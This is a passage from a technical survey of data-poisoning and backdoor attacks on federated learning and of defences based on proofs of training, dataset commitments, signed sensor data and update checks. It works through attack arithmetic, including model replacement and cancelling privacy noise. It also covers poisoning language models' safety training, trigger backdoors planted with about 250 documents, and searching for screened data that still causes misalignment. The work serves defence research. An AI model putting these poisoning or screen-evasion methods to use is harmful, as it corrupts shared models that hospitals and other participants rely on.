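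where $w$ is the shared model and $w_a$ the backdoored one. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, the shared parameter is 0.40, and training has nearly finished, so the nine honest clients return about 0.40. The attacker wants 0.60. If it submits 0.60, the average is only 0.42. If it magnifies its change tenfold and submits 2.40, the average is 0.60.

A contract that verifies training would reject 2.40 unless the client found data that produce it. Such data may exist for simple models, where, under certain conditions, poisoned data can reach the same targets as crafted gradients.

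Wang and colleagues also let their attackers pull the model back towards the shared one during training to make it look less unusual. With careful tuning, this attack passed every filter they tried, while the strictest filters usually stopped attacks that only altered data. The declared procedure does not include pulling the model back, so the attacker could not prove such an update directly. Verified training would therefore make some attacks weaker and easier to detect.

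Crafted updates do not always outperform poisoned data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, compared 15 attacks. The table gives averages over their defences, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data among clients:

| Attack | What the client changes | MNIST: success / ordinary accuracy | CIFAR-10: success / ordinary accuracy |
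|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Data | 26.6% / 91.5% | 9.1% / 70.1% |
| BadNets, a simple backdoor with a visible trigger | Data | 73.3% / 94.2% | 74.2% / 69.7% |
| Model replacement | Data, training and update | 58.4% / 69.9% | 57.3% / 63.4% |
| Neurotoxin, which alters parameters that honest clients rarely change | Data and update | 52.2% / 82.9% | 25.5% / 69.0% |

Without an attack, average accuracy was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. The simple backdoor succeeded more often than model replacement and did less harm to ordinary accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity. The more elaborate attacks must be tuned to the dataset and the training algorithm, and poor tuning can make training fail. The averages also include runs with defences that catch magnified updates, so little can be concluded from them about a federation without such defences.

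### When the procedure includes privacy noise

In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison in federations that use differential privacy but do not filter updates. Each client limits the size of every example's gradient and adds random noise, so its update reveals little about any single record. A smaller value of the parameter $\varepsilon$ means more noise and stronger protection.

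On MNIST, 30 of 120 clients trained in each round. The attackers put a white square on half of their images and gave those images the label they wanted. They then did one of three things:

- They added the noise as required.
- They left it out.
- They used RING, the paper's own attack, in which each attacker adds noise that looks normal but the attackers' noise cancels in the sum. For example, if two attackers draw 3 and 1, each subtracts the average of 2, and they add 1 and −1.

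| Attackers among 30 clients | Required noise | No noise | Cancelling noise (RING) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.9% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 96.6% | 99.95% | 99.98% |

These success rates are for $\varepsilon = 5$, and ordinary accuracy was between 89% and 92% throughout. At $\varepsilon = 1$, six attackers who complied reached a 77% success rate, compared with over 99% for the other two strategies, but ordinary accuracy fell to between 79% and 84%.

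A proof can force clients to add noise. If clients also cannot choose the noise, as in Rückel and colleagues' system, attackers could not leave it out or make it cancel. The backdoor's success rate would then fall from almost 90% to about 41% with two attackers, but the proof would make little difference with six.

Li and colleagues' attackers do not exactly match a verified client, because they can choose their own step size and number of training passes, while a proof would also hold clients to set values for these. Requiring noise also has a drawback for the federation, because it makes poisoned updates harder to tell from honest ones.

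### How many attackers are realistic

Many experiments assume that attackers control a fifth or more of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that this would be very hard in a large system. A quarter of the installations of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, would be 250 million devices. They consider 0.1% of clients a realistic limit for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01% for attackers who craft updates, because those attackers must break into each device.

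They simulated such attacks with plain averaging and between 1,000 and 34,000 clients. The attacks aimed to reduce accuracy on all inputs:

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Crafted updates did more damage with a tenth as many attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated federations of 50 clients, the scale of a group of banks or hospitals, and found data poisoning completely ineffective there.

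Newer results support this for false labels but less so for backdoors. In the sketch experiment, one attacker in ten had almost no effect with either method. In the privacy experiment, two attackers among 30 clients achieved a backdoor success rate of 41%. On tweets, two compliant attackers reached 93%, but that model classified only 65% of ordinary tweets correctly as positive or negative, so it may have given some triggered tweets the attackers' label even without the backdoor. Wang and colleagues needed even fewer attackers because they chose inputs that honest clients lacked.

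Several assumptions behind the low limits also fit a blockchain federation poorly. A client that owns its device does not have to break into it, and in a federation of ten hospitals, one dishonest member is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator prevents Sybil attacks, in which one party joins under many identities. On an open blockchain, anyone can create more accounts, and each could submit a valid proof for a dataset that its owner invented. A fixed list of members, as in the smartwatch prototype, keeps these extra accounts out.

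Shejwalkar and colleagues also leave out attackers who see the current model and adapt their poisoned data to it, because anyone with that much access could send crafted updates instead. Verified training prevents crafted updates, but federated clients still receive the current model, so attackers who adapt their data to it become the main case to test. Bouaziz and colleagues' invented images are an example of such data.

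A poisoner can also gain influence by using a larger dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues let a poisoner use up to 100 times as many records as an average client, and found that limiting dataset size was a highly effective defence. Under Federated Averaging, a client with 100 times the average amount of data would have 67% of the weight in a round with 49 average clients. The smartwatch prototype's fixed batches and equal weights prevent this.

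### Language models

Poisoned data can weaken a language model's safety training without a trigger. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), malicious clients generated unsafe examples automatically and fine-tuned on them in the normal way. This reduced the rate of safe responses by as much as 70%, and existing defences recovered at most four percentage points. The clients could still produce a valid proof of fine-tuning for these updates, because the procedure is the same whether or not the examples are safe.

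Research on central training suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

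In that study, all the documents went into one training run. The result may not carry over to a federation, where a client's examples affect only its own update, which the server then averages with the others. The sketch experiment cannot show whether it does, because the total amount of data was fixed and the number and share of poisoned images rose together. A suitable test would add honest clients while keeping the number of poisoned examples constant.

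### When plain averaging is the better rule

Plain averaging can beat rules that limit outliers when attackers change only labels, as Peng and colleagues showed in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. The reason lies in how far false labels can move the average. Suppose the attackers have a share $\delta$ of the weight, the honest updates average $h$, and the attackers' updates average $p$. The overall average is then off by

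$$\|(1-\delta)h + \delta p - h\| = \delta\,\|p - h\|.$$

An attacker that can send anything can make this error as large as it likes, but false labels have less effect. In a last layer like the one Perifanis and Pavlidis train, the gradient for one example is $(q - e_y)z^\top$, where $z$ is the output of the frozen layers, $q$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in the position of the label and 0 elsewhere. A different label changes only $e_y$, so it changes the gradient by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|z\|$.

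Rules that limit outliers introduce error when honest clients differ. Suppose six honest clients report 0 and three report 1 because their patients are different. The honest average is 0.33. A tenth client has false labels, which let it report anything between −1 and 1. If it reports −1, the average is 0.2, which is off by 0.13. The median is 0 whatever the tenth client reports, which is off by 0.33, because the three unusual clients' values do not affect it. If the attacker could report −10, the average would be off by 1.03 and the median would be the better choice.

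Verified training makes it harder to report −10, which strengthens the case for averaging. Averaging also takes little computation in a contract, even when the updates are encrypted, as in *Federify*. But a client that invents its inputs can increase $\|z\|$, so the proof would also have to limit the inputs. Peng and colleagues' result fits best where the inputs come from a trusted source and the client supplies only the labels. For example, a hospital scanner might sign each image while staff enter the diagnosis.

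### Attacks the experiments leave out

None of the experiments in this section generated proofs for the poisoned updates. Most of the networks are also far too large for existing blockchain systems to prove their training. The smartwatch prototype trains 60 parameters on at most 40 records per cycle, and these experiments give little indication of how many poisoned records an attack on it would need.

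The experiments also do not measure how much a commitment hinders an attacker. A direct test would compare the same attacker's results using one fixed set of false records, like Tolpegin and colleagues' relabelled images, with those using new false records for every batch, like Bouaziz and colleagues' images.

A proof system can also create weaknesses that ordinary training code lacks. Xing and colleagues' approximation of the sigmoid, for example, gives about 32 at $x = 3.2$, where the true value is 0.96, because its denominator is close to zero there. The difference between prediction and label, which normally cannot exceed 1, would be more than 30 and could produce a very large gradient. If the proof does not restrict the range of $x$, a client could look for data that lead to such a value, follow the declared procedure exactly, and submit an update that ordinary training could not produce.

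## Binding the data to a commitment or a certified source

A proof of training leaves the choice of dataset to the client. A commitment makes the client choose early and keep to its choice. If a measuring device must sign the data, the client can train only on records that the device signed.

### A Merkle tree over the dataset

Suppose a hospital has four scans, $r_1$ to $r_4$. To build a Merkle tree, it attaches a secret random number $s_i$, called a salt, to each scan and computes

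$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, s_i), \quad h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \quad h = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}),$$

where $H$ is a hash function. It publishes only the root $h$.

To open $r_3$ later, the hospital reveals $r_3$, $s_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier recomputes $h_3$, then $h_{34}$, then $h$, and compares the result with the published root. To pass off another scan as $r_3$, the hospital would need two inputs with the same hash, which nobody can find if the hash function is sound. The salts protect the other patients, because without them someone who sees $h_4$ could hash guesses about the fourth record until one matched.

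In a proof of training, this calculation becomes part of the list of equations. The scans, the salts and the intermediate hashes stay in the witness, and only the root is public. With 10,000 scans, the path from a scan to the root passes at most 14 levels, so a proof for a batch of 40 scans needs about 600 hash computations. Rebuilding the whole tree would need about 20,000.

If the hospital opens only the batch, it could still commit to 10,000 true scans and 10,000 false ones and decide in each round which to use. To prevent this, the procedure must either dictate which records go into each batch, for example with a seed that becomes public after the commitment, or require the client to use every record.

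Rizzini and colleagues describe how a client can use the same tree to prove that a given item appears in none of its batches, which would be useful after a patient withdraws consent. The commitment itself takes little time. For VPFL, a scheme that lets third parties verify federated learning, they list 26 milliseconds to produce the evidence and 39 to check it in a test on handwritten digits. But VPFL proves only that the client included committed data, not that its update came from training on them.

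### What an early commitment prevents

If the contract accepts a client's root before it publishes the current model, the client cannot design records for that model. This rules out attacks like that of Bouaziz and colleagues, who computed new images for every batch. It does not stop false records that work with any model. Tolpegin and colleagues' relabelled dog images and Wang and colleagues' 784 images of Southwest planes were fixed datasets, so the attackers could have committed to them before the first round.

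The commitment also helps less when the client already knows most of the model. If a federation starts from a public pretrained network and trains only the last layer, a client can design poisoned images for the frozen layers before it commits.

Datasets also grow. A hospital that admits new patients needs a new root, and every new root is a chance to add records tailored to the current model. The contract could accept new roots only at set intervals, require proof that the old records are still there, and make new records wait several rounds before use. By then the model will have changed from the one the client saw. But the model changes little between rounds late in training, so the delay protects least in the rounds that Tolpegin and colleagues found most important.

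A commitment can also fix the number of records. The proof can include a count of them, so a client that holds 100 examples can no longer gain weight in the average just by claiming 9,100. It can still fill the tree with copied or made-up records unless the federation caps the tree's size.

### Audits and tracing

An auditor can recheck a stored proof without seeing any data. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), a framework for proving that a federation followed its own rules, relies on this. Its proofs need no exchange of messages, so anyone with a round's public records can verify them again later. Rechecking can reveal that a verifier accepted invalid proofs, but not that the records themselves are false.

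To look for false labels, the auditor has to see some of the data. After the hospital has committed to its dataset, the contract could draw random positions in the Merkle tree. For each position, the hospital reveals the scan, its label, its salt and the hashes on the path to the root. The auditor then compares the label with a source outside the hospital's control, such as an independent laboratory's report or a second radiologist's opinion.

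If a fraction $f$ of the records is false, a sample of $s$ records contains at least one false record with a probability of about

$$1 - (1 - f)^s.$$

If 100 of 10,000 scans are false, an auditor who checks a sample of 300 finds at least one false scan 95% of the time. With only 10 false scans, the chance falls to 26%. The auditor sees 3% of the records, compared with 41% after five passes in the earlier example of repeated training.

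Such audits let a deposit deter data poisoning. When the contract checks only the training, a client with false records never loses its deposit. If the contract audits one client in 20 and each audit has a 95% chance of finding the poison, a client that poisons its data has a 4.75% chance of losing its deposit. A deposit of just over 21 times the gain from poisoning is then enough to deter it. But honest clients' datasets contain mistakes too, so a single wrong label cannot justify a penalty. The auditor would have to look for a pattern, such as errors that all label tumours as healthy tissue.

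The hospital must also keep the records and salts, because nobody can reconstruct a scan from a hash. The contract could treat a failure to open a record as a failed audit. This rule conflicts with a patient's right to have data deleted. Rizzini and colleagues list keeping audits meaningful despite such deletions as an open challenge.

Commitments could also help trace a culprit. Suppose a federation discovers that its finished model classifies any sketch with a certain white pattern in the corner as a doughnut. It could ask every client to prove that none of its committed records combines this pattern with the label "doughnut". The proof only has to compare a few pixels and a label for each record, and it reveals nothing else about the data. A client that cannot produce this proof becomes a suspect. If the original proofs of training also opened the same root, a client cannot pass this check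 with a clean dataset that it never used.

To find a yellow sticker in photographs of road signs, the proof would need to contain an image recogniser, which takes far more computation. Images that an attacker has optimised to imitate a gradient may have no visible feature to search for. A match also doesn't identify who falsified a record, only who held it, and a hospital may have bought mislabelled scans in good faith.

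### Signed data inside the proof

Lee and colleagues extend the smartwatch prototype of Heiss and colleagues so that a client can train only on batches signed by a certified device. The client checks the signature inside its proof of training, because the contract must not see the health data and the signature does not cover the submitted parameters:

1. **Certificate.** A certificate authority tests a device and signs its public key. The resulting certificate stays on the device, where the client can read it. The contract stores the authority's own public key.
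2. **Private registration.** The client proves that it knows a device key and a valid certificate for it. The proof also computes a commitment to the device key, called the device handle. The contract checks the proof and stores the handle, without learning the key or the certificate.
3. **Signed batch.** In each cycle the device collects a fixed number of records, builds a Merkle tree over them and signs the root.
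4. **Combined proof.** The client proves that the records give this root, that the device's signature on it is valid, that the device key matches the registered handle, and that training on these records turns the shared model into the submitted one.
5. **Contract check.** The contract verifies the proof, looks up the handle and adds the new parameters to the average.

The signature covers the root of the whole batch, so the client cannot drop or change any record in it. In Heiss and colleagues' easier case, everyone trusts a third party more than the client. Here, that third party is the maker and certifier of the device.

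The signature adds little work compared with the proof of training:

| Records per batch | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations without signatures (millions) | 2.24 | 4.52 | 6.80 | 9.08 |
| Equations with signatures (millions) | 2.40 | 4.69 | 6.98 | 9.27 |
| Increase in equations | 7.3% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gas per update without signatures (millions) | 2.32 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
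| Gas per update with signatures (millions) | 2.60 | 2.69 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| Increase in gas | 12.2% | 13.7% | 14.5% | 13.4% |

There are roughly 152,000 extra equations for the batch as a whole and 1,000 for each record. The fixed part is almost the same size as the registration proof, which has 150,696 equations and also checks one signature and one handle. Hashing a record takes few equations because Lee and colleagues chose Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs. Training takes far more, at about 228,000 per record. The extra equations add three to four seconds to the time needed to produce the proof.

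Each device registers only once, which costs 559,376 gas, about a fifth of the cost of one update. The results table attributes the version without signatures to Xing and colleagues, but this is probably a mistake, because the text repeatedly names Heiss and colleagues' prototype, which uses the same network and data.

Lee and colleagues tested a single client on a single machine, using web servers in place of a real sensor and certificate authority. They also had to choose a signature scheme that takes little computation to check inside this kind of proof. A medical device already on the market that signs in another format would need new software, or the client would need a larger proof.

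### What a device's signature leaves open

A sensor measures whatever it is exposed to. Someone else in the patient's household can wear the smartwatch, and a street camera can photograph a picture on a screen. The device correctly signs what its sensor recorded, but the measurements don't describe the patient or the street.

If a client extracts the signing key from its device, it can sign invented records, and every proof based on them is valid. A software error can also let a device sign false data, even if the key stays secret. In 2025 Nikon added signed proof of origin to its Z6 III camera, following C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image comes from. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would sign a photograph it should have rejected. According to heise online's *Nikon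 struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the photographer Adam Horshack got around the check with the built-in multiple-exposure function, which could combine several raw images, one of them from a camera without the signing feature, into a picture that passed as authentic.

Nikon suspended the service and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. A federation that relied on such cameras would have lost all their owners at once, including the honest ones. It would also have to remove the owners' handles from the contract, and Lee and colleagues describe no procedure for this. The owners' updates that the contract had already averaged would remain in the shared model, though the handles could at least be used to identify them.

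The certificate authority can also cheat. Lee and colleagues point out that it could certify nonexistent devices, giving one party many identities, or refuse to certify devices that work. For future work, they suggest dividing the authority's role among several parties.

A client can also mislead by choosing which true records to submit. Suppose a watch has signed four batches with average pulses of 60, 70, 80 and 90. The overall average is 75, but a client that submits only the last two batches reports 85. If the contract required consecutive numbers from Lee and colleagues' signed batch counter, the client could not skip batches, although the wearer could still take the watch off. Shumailov and colleagues damaged models using only genuine, correctly labelled images, which suggests that this kind of selection deserves attention.

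### Labels that no sensor measures

Lee and colleagues do not explicitly say whether their devices sign the labels. The device signs an object called "learning data", which presumably contains the labels, because training needs them and the training function's only other input is the shared model. But in the experiment, the labels are the activities that eight people were told to perform, which the wearable sensors did not measure. In the paper's motivating example, the labels are states of health such as "good" or "critical", which a blood-pressure monitor does not measure either. Somebody has to enter them, and if the device signs what its owner types in, the signature does not show that the diagnosis is correct.

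If the signature does not cover the labels, the client can choose them freely. For some models, this removes most of the benefit of signing the inputs. In the linear regression of Rückel and colleagues, a client can label the inputs with the predictions of the model it wants, and this works just as well when the inputs are genuine and signed. Limiting the size of the labels would restrict the client somewhat.

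A client has less freedom when it trains a classifier, because it can only swap one class for another. It cannot use images tailored to imitate a gradient or invent a rare input to carry a backdoor. It could still photograph a real stop sign with a yellow sticker on it, have the camera sign the picture, and label it as a speed limit sign.

A second signature can cover the label. A pathology laboratory could sign its diagnosis together with the hash of the scan, and the proof could check both signatures. The hospital could then falsify neither the scan nor the diagnosis, but the federation would have to trust the laboratory as well as the maker of the scanner. A single device is enough when the label is a later measurement from the same device. For example, in a model that forecasts electricity use, the label is the same meter's reading an hour later.

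### Sensing and training on the same small device

In *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) test SLAPP using the example of forecasting electricity use. SLAPP covers the path from the sensor to the finished update on one cheap microcontroller. VerifiableFL also tracks data through several tasks, but it begins when the client prepares its dataset.

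The chip has a protected area that ordinary software cannot change. The server sends signed requests of three kinds:

- **Setup** empties the dataset.
- **Collect** takes one sensor reading and appends it.
- **Train** trains the received model on the stored readings.

For each request, the protected code checks the server's signature and a counter that prevents replays. It switches off interrupts so that no other program can interfere, and hashes the device's whole program memory. Then it runs the requested function in the ordinary part of the chip. Before the function uses the dataset, the protected code compares the dataset's hash with the one it stored after the previous request. If they differ, it does not issue a proof. Otherwise, it stores the new hash at the end and signs the result.

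The server therefore verifies, without seeing the data, that the dataset began empty, that the expected program read every value from the sensor, that nothing changed the values between reading and training, and that the update came from training on them. Because the server decides when to request readings, it also detects any that the client omits. This makes it harder for the client to use genuine data selectively than in Lee and colleagues' system.

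The test board had a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of working memory. Training a network of eight neurons on 120 hourly readings took 3.8 seconds, including the proof. Each reading took about 0.7 seconds, almost all of it spent hashing the program memory. Lee and colleagues' client needed more than two and a half minutes on an ordinary computer to prove one training step on 40 records. SLAPP avoids this delay by relying on the chip instead of a zero-knowledge proof.

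In simulated attacks, SLAPP detected both a changed dataset and a changed update. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes claim perfect detection, but only against attackers who take over the device's software. They exclude attacks on the hardware and on the sensor's physical surroundings. These assumptions suit a company worried about malware on its customers' devices better than one that suspects the customers themselves. In the prototype, the energy meter is a separate module connected to the board, so an owner could replace it with something that sends invented readings. The expected program would read them, and SLAPP would issue a valid proof.

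The proofs go to a server. In the version tested on electricity data, they are authenticated with a secret key that the server and the device share. A smart contract cannot keep such a key secret because everyone can read its contents, so it would need the public-key version, which takes about one second per request.

### Proving that the model fits the committed data

In the basic version of PoCoFL, the client commits to its dataset and its update. It then proves that the updated model's error on the committed data is below an agreed threshold and that the client's weight in the average equals the number of committed records. These proofs do not verify the training itself, but a federation can substitute other rules, including a full proof of training.

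George and colleagues simulated 100 clients training on handwritten digits. In two of the 100 rounds, 20 clients submitted a model that classifies every image as a 0. When the server enforced the error threshold, the final accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 33.1% when it accepted every model. In these simulations, they checked the threshold directly, without proofs. In separate tests, a proof covering four images took 80 seconds to produce on a large server and 0.9 seconds to check.

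The rule works here because a model that always predicts 0 makes many errors on ordinary digits. If the attackers had committed only to images of zeros, or labelled every image as a 0, the same model would have made almost no errors and passed. George and colleagues state that the proof does not show the data are genuine or representative. They suggest that clients register their datasets when they join, and that a federation can add signatures from the data's source.

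A client could commit to genuine, signed data, write a backdoor directly into its update and still meet the error threshold, because a backdoored model makes few errors on ordinary images. A proof of training would prevent this, and the client would instead need data that produce the backdoor. The threshold can also disadvantage honest clients, because a hospital with unusually difficult cases may have a higher error than the others.

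George and colleagues connect their framework to the European Union's AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Under the Act, data governance covers the origin and quality of training data, so it has to include more than a proof about committed records.

### Would a content screen help?

A client could also prove that every record in its tree passed a screening program that rejects unsuitable data. Proving the screen's result takes less computation than proving training. Rizzini and colleagues estimate that proving a training step takes about 100 times as much computation as proving a single run of a model. The client could instead run the screen on protected hardware, as in VerifiableFL's test with a filter for toxic text.

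Simple data checks help somewhat. In the experiments of Farhadkhani and colleagues, checking that pixel values were within the valid range forced attackers to use many more images. In federated training of language models, a filter could reject openly dangerous instructions like those the malicious clients generated in the study by Ye and colleagues. For medical scans, though, a program that could reliably recognise a wrong diagnosis would already do the job the hospitals are training their model to do.

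Screening a language model's training examples one at a time can also miss data that are harmful in combination. Fine-tuning on narrow material can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites several studies that produced this effect with harmless or seemingly unrelated data, in which a content filter would find little to flag.

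Data that passed a screen could therefore still make a model misaligned, and a malicious client could search for such data. To prove in zero knowledge that its data passed, the client needs the screen's complete program, so it can test any number of datasets on its own computer and commit only to one that passes. Protected hardware could hide the program and limit the number of attempts, but a client with several devices would get a new set of attempts on each. Averaging with honest clients' updates would still weaken the effect of any poisoned data that a single client got past the screen.

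## Checking the update or the model instead

A federation can also test what the client submits without examining the records. Proving these checks usually takes far less computation than proving training. They can measure the size of the change, the accuracy of the new model, or its similarity to other models. But a client that trains correctly on poisoned data often submits an update that looks ordinary by all three measures.

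### Size limits

Under secure aggregation, the server receives only masked updates and cannot measure them itself. ACORN, a 2023 system by Bell and colleagues, has each client prove that its hidden update stays within agreed limits. As Rizzini and colleagues describe it, three proofs accompany every update:

- The client computed the masked update correctly from values it has committed to.
- Every number in the update lies in a fixed range.
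- The update meets further limits, such as a maximum L2 norm.

The L2 norm is the ordinary length of a vector. For a change of (0.3, −0.4, 0), it is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. ACORN can also limit the largest absolute value of any entry (0.4 in this example) or the number of nonzero entries (two).

The range proof also protects the norm proof. These proofs use arithmetic modulo a large prime, so a sum that reaches the prime wraps around to zero. Modulo 101, for example, the vector (10, 1) has a squared length of $10^2 + 1^2 = 101$, which counts as 0. If the range proof limits each entry to at most 7, the two squares add up to at most 98, so the sum cannot wrap around and make a long vector appear short.

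A norm limit caps what one client can do in a round. With $n$ equally weighted clients, the new model is

$$w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \Delta_k, \qquad \|\Delta_k\| \le B,$$

so one client contributes at most $B/n$ to the change, and $m$ colluding clients at most $mB/n$. In the earlier example of model replacement, ten clients shared a parameter of 0.40, and the attacker submitted 2.40 to raise the average to 0.60. If no client may change the parameter by more than 0.05, the attacker can submit at most 0.45, and the average rises to 0.405.

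Whether such small shifts add up depends on the honest clients. If their training pulls the parameter halfway back to 0.40 in every round, the parameter settles at about 0.411. But if their data have no effect on it, it reaches 0.60 after 40 rounds. A backdoor built on inputs that honest clients lack is closer to the second case.

The cap also depends on clients being unable to inflate their own weight. A client that raises its weight from 0.1 to 0.91 by exaggerating its number of examples has about nine times the influence within the same limit.

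Rizzini and colleagues list these costs for ACORN, with clients running on a laptop processor:

| Model | Client's time for the proofs | Server's time per client | Size of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 3.9 s | 18 ms | 1.8 KB |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 17.4 s | 72 ms | 1.8 KB |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 75.6 s | 286 ms | 2.0 KB |
| Text network, Shakespeare | 226 s | Not reported | 2.2 KB |

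The server would need about two and a half minutes per round to check ResNet-20 updates from 500 clients one after another. By comparison, the smartwatch prototype needed 168 seconds to prove one training step for a model with only 60 parameters.

ACORN leaves the checking to a server. In *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026), smart contracts check that the size of a client's change to the model falls between two limits, $L_t \le \|\Delta\| \le B_t$. A committee sets $B_t$ to a multiple of the median change in the previous round and $L_t$ to a fraction of $B_t$. The lower limit catches a free-rider that returns the shared model untouched, but not one that adds random numbers of the right size. For a model with 1.3 million parameters, the proof takes 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, and checking it uses 38,000 gas on the paper's test network. The gas figure is the same for a model with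 3,600 parameters, which is surprising because ACORN uses the same type of proof and its checking time grows with the model.

Size limits work best against magnified updates. A hospital that relabels its scans trains with the same step size and number of passes as everyone else, so its update will often be about as large as theirs. False labels can make the update somewhat larger, because the model's errors on them are larger, but the limit has to allow for honest hospitals with unusual patients.

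### Accuracy scores

A client can instead prove that its model classifies a certain share of a test set correctly, which covers how the model was run but not how it was trained. In VerifBFL, by Bellachia and colleagues, a contract checks such a proof. For a small network on MNIST, Rizzini and colleagues list 82 seconds to produce the proof and 0.64 seconds to check it, after a one-time setup of 13 minutes. Proofs for larger models take longer. In ZK-HybridFL, a proof covering ten test examples for the model with 1.3 million parameters takes 665 seconds on a CPU or 76 seconds on a GPU, and requires a 31 GB proving key.

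Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning*, use accuracy proofs to decide who adds the next block to the chain:

1. Each client trains its model and commits to it.
2. The task publisher, who started the project, then sends the client test images with their correct labels.
3. The client proves how many of these images its committed model classifies correctly.
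4. The clients check the proofs in order of accuracy, starting with the highest. The first proof that two-thirds of them accept makes its owner the leader.
5. The leader checks the remaining proofs, averages the models that reach the required accuracy, and adds the result to the chain.

Fu and colleagues call this "Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training", but the proof concerns only the finished model, which the client could have trained by any procedure and on any data. They report that the system is unaffected when a third of the clients are malicious. In the attack they describe, a client tries to become leader by overstating its model's accuracy. A sound accuracy proof rules this out, but it does not show how well the system would resist poisoned data.

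An accuracy threshold is also a weak defence against free-riding, although Rizzini and colleagues suggest that it arguably prevents free-riding. A client can return the shared model it received and prove a good score, because that model already has roughly the current accuracy. To prevent this, the threshold would have to require an improvement, which honest clients may also fail to achieve late in training.

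### Who supplies the test data

In ZK-HybridFL, clients choose their own test data. Each client commits to its new model and to a test batch from its own records, then proves the model's error on that batch. Taherpour and Wang prefer private test data because a public test set covers a limited variety of cases, and a client's changing scores on it could reveal something about its training data. But they acknowledge that a client can pick examples its model already handles well, or invent easy ones. A hospital with false labels can therefore get an excellent score, as it can with PoCoFL's error threshold.

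Small batches make the score unreliable even without cheating. A model that is right 80% of the time gets all ten of ten random examples right 11% of the time. A client that chooses the ten examples can guarantee a perfect score by picking ones the model gets right.

As a remedy, Taherpour and Wang add a small public set of a few hundred examples. Any participant can run a submitted model on this set and object if the error differs from the client's stated error by more than 0.01. This reintroduces the kind of public test that the private data were supposed to replace. Honest clients could also face objections, because a client such as a children's hospital will often have a different error on its own X-rays than on a general set.

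The paper's penalties are also inconsistent. In their security argument, Taherpour and Wang assume that a client caught in this way loses part of its stake, the tokens it has deposited. Elsewhere, they write that they do not penalise whoever submits an invalid block, because it may be an honest mistake, and that only a challenger who objects wrongly loses tokens.

Fu and colleagues' order of events is better because the client must commit to its model before it sees the images, so it cannot adapt the model to them. But after the first round the client has the images and can train on them, unless the publisher supplies new ones every round. Their experiments run for 200 rounds, so new sets of 1,000 images would require 200,000 labelled images, nearly three times as many as MNIST contains. The publisher also needs correct labels and images that represent all the clients' cases. A group of hospitals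 may have formed a federation because none of them has such a collection.

### Why a backdoor leaves the score unchanged

Even an honest publisher with perfect labels can measure a model only on the inputs in the test set. Suppose the set has 10,000 photographs of road signs, none with the attacker's yellow sticker. A clean model and a backdoored one can give the same 10,000 answers and get the same score. If ten photographs show a stop sign with the sticker, and the backdoored model misreads all ten, its accuracy is 0.1 percentage points lower. Honest clients' models can easily differ by more than that.

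Attackers have good reason to keep ordinary accuracy high. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attack must not noticeably reduce a model's usefulness, because the participants would otherwise detect it and repeat the training. The paper also points out that there are too many possible triggers and target labels for a defender to know what to look for. A publisher who already knew about the sticker could add it to some test images, but would then have little need for the test.

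False labels are easier to find this way. If a client's model classifies every dog as a cat, it gets at least 10% of a balanced ten-class test set wrong, and a minimum score for each class would expose it. But the model of an honest client with no pictures of dogs may also do badly on them after several passes over that client's data. Strict minimums would therefore favour clients with examples of every class, but federated learning is most useful when the clients' data differ.

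### Comparing the update with other models

Similarity checks usually rely on the cosine similarity of two vectors,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The result depends on what the update is compared with. In the algorithm Veri-CS-FL, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, it is a benchmark model. ZK-HybridFL uses the client's previous model, and Lesaignoux and colleagues use the average of all the clients.

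| System | Who proves the similarity | What it compares | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veri-CS-FL | Client | The client's model and a benchmark trained on clean data | The highest scores |
| ZK-HybridFL | Client | The model's internal values before and after training | Scores below a limit |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | Server | Each update and the average of all updates | Scores above a threshold |

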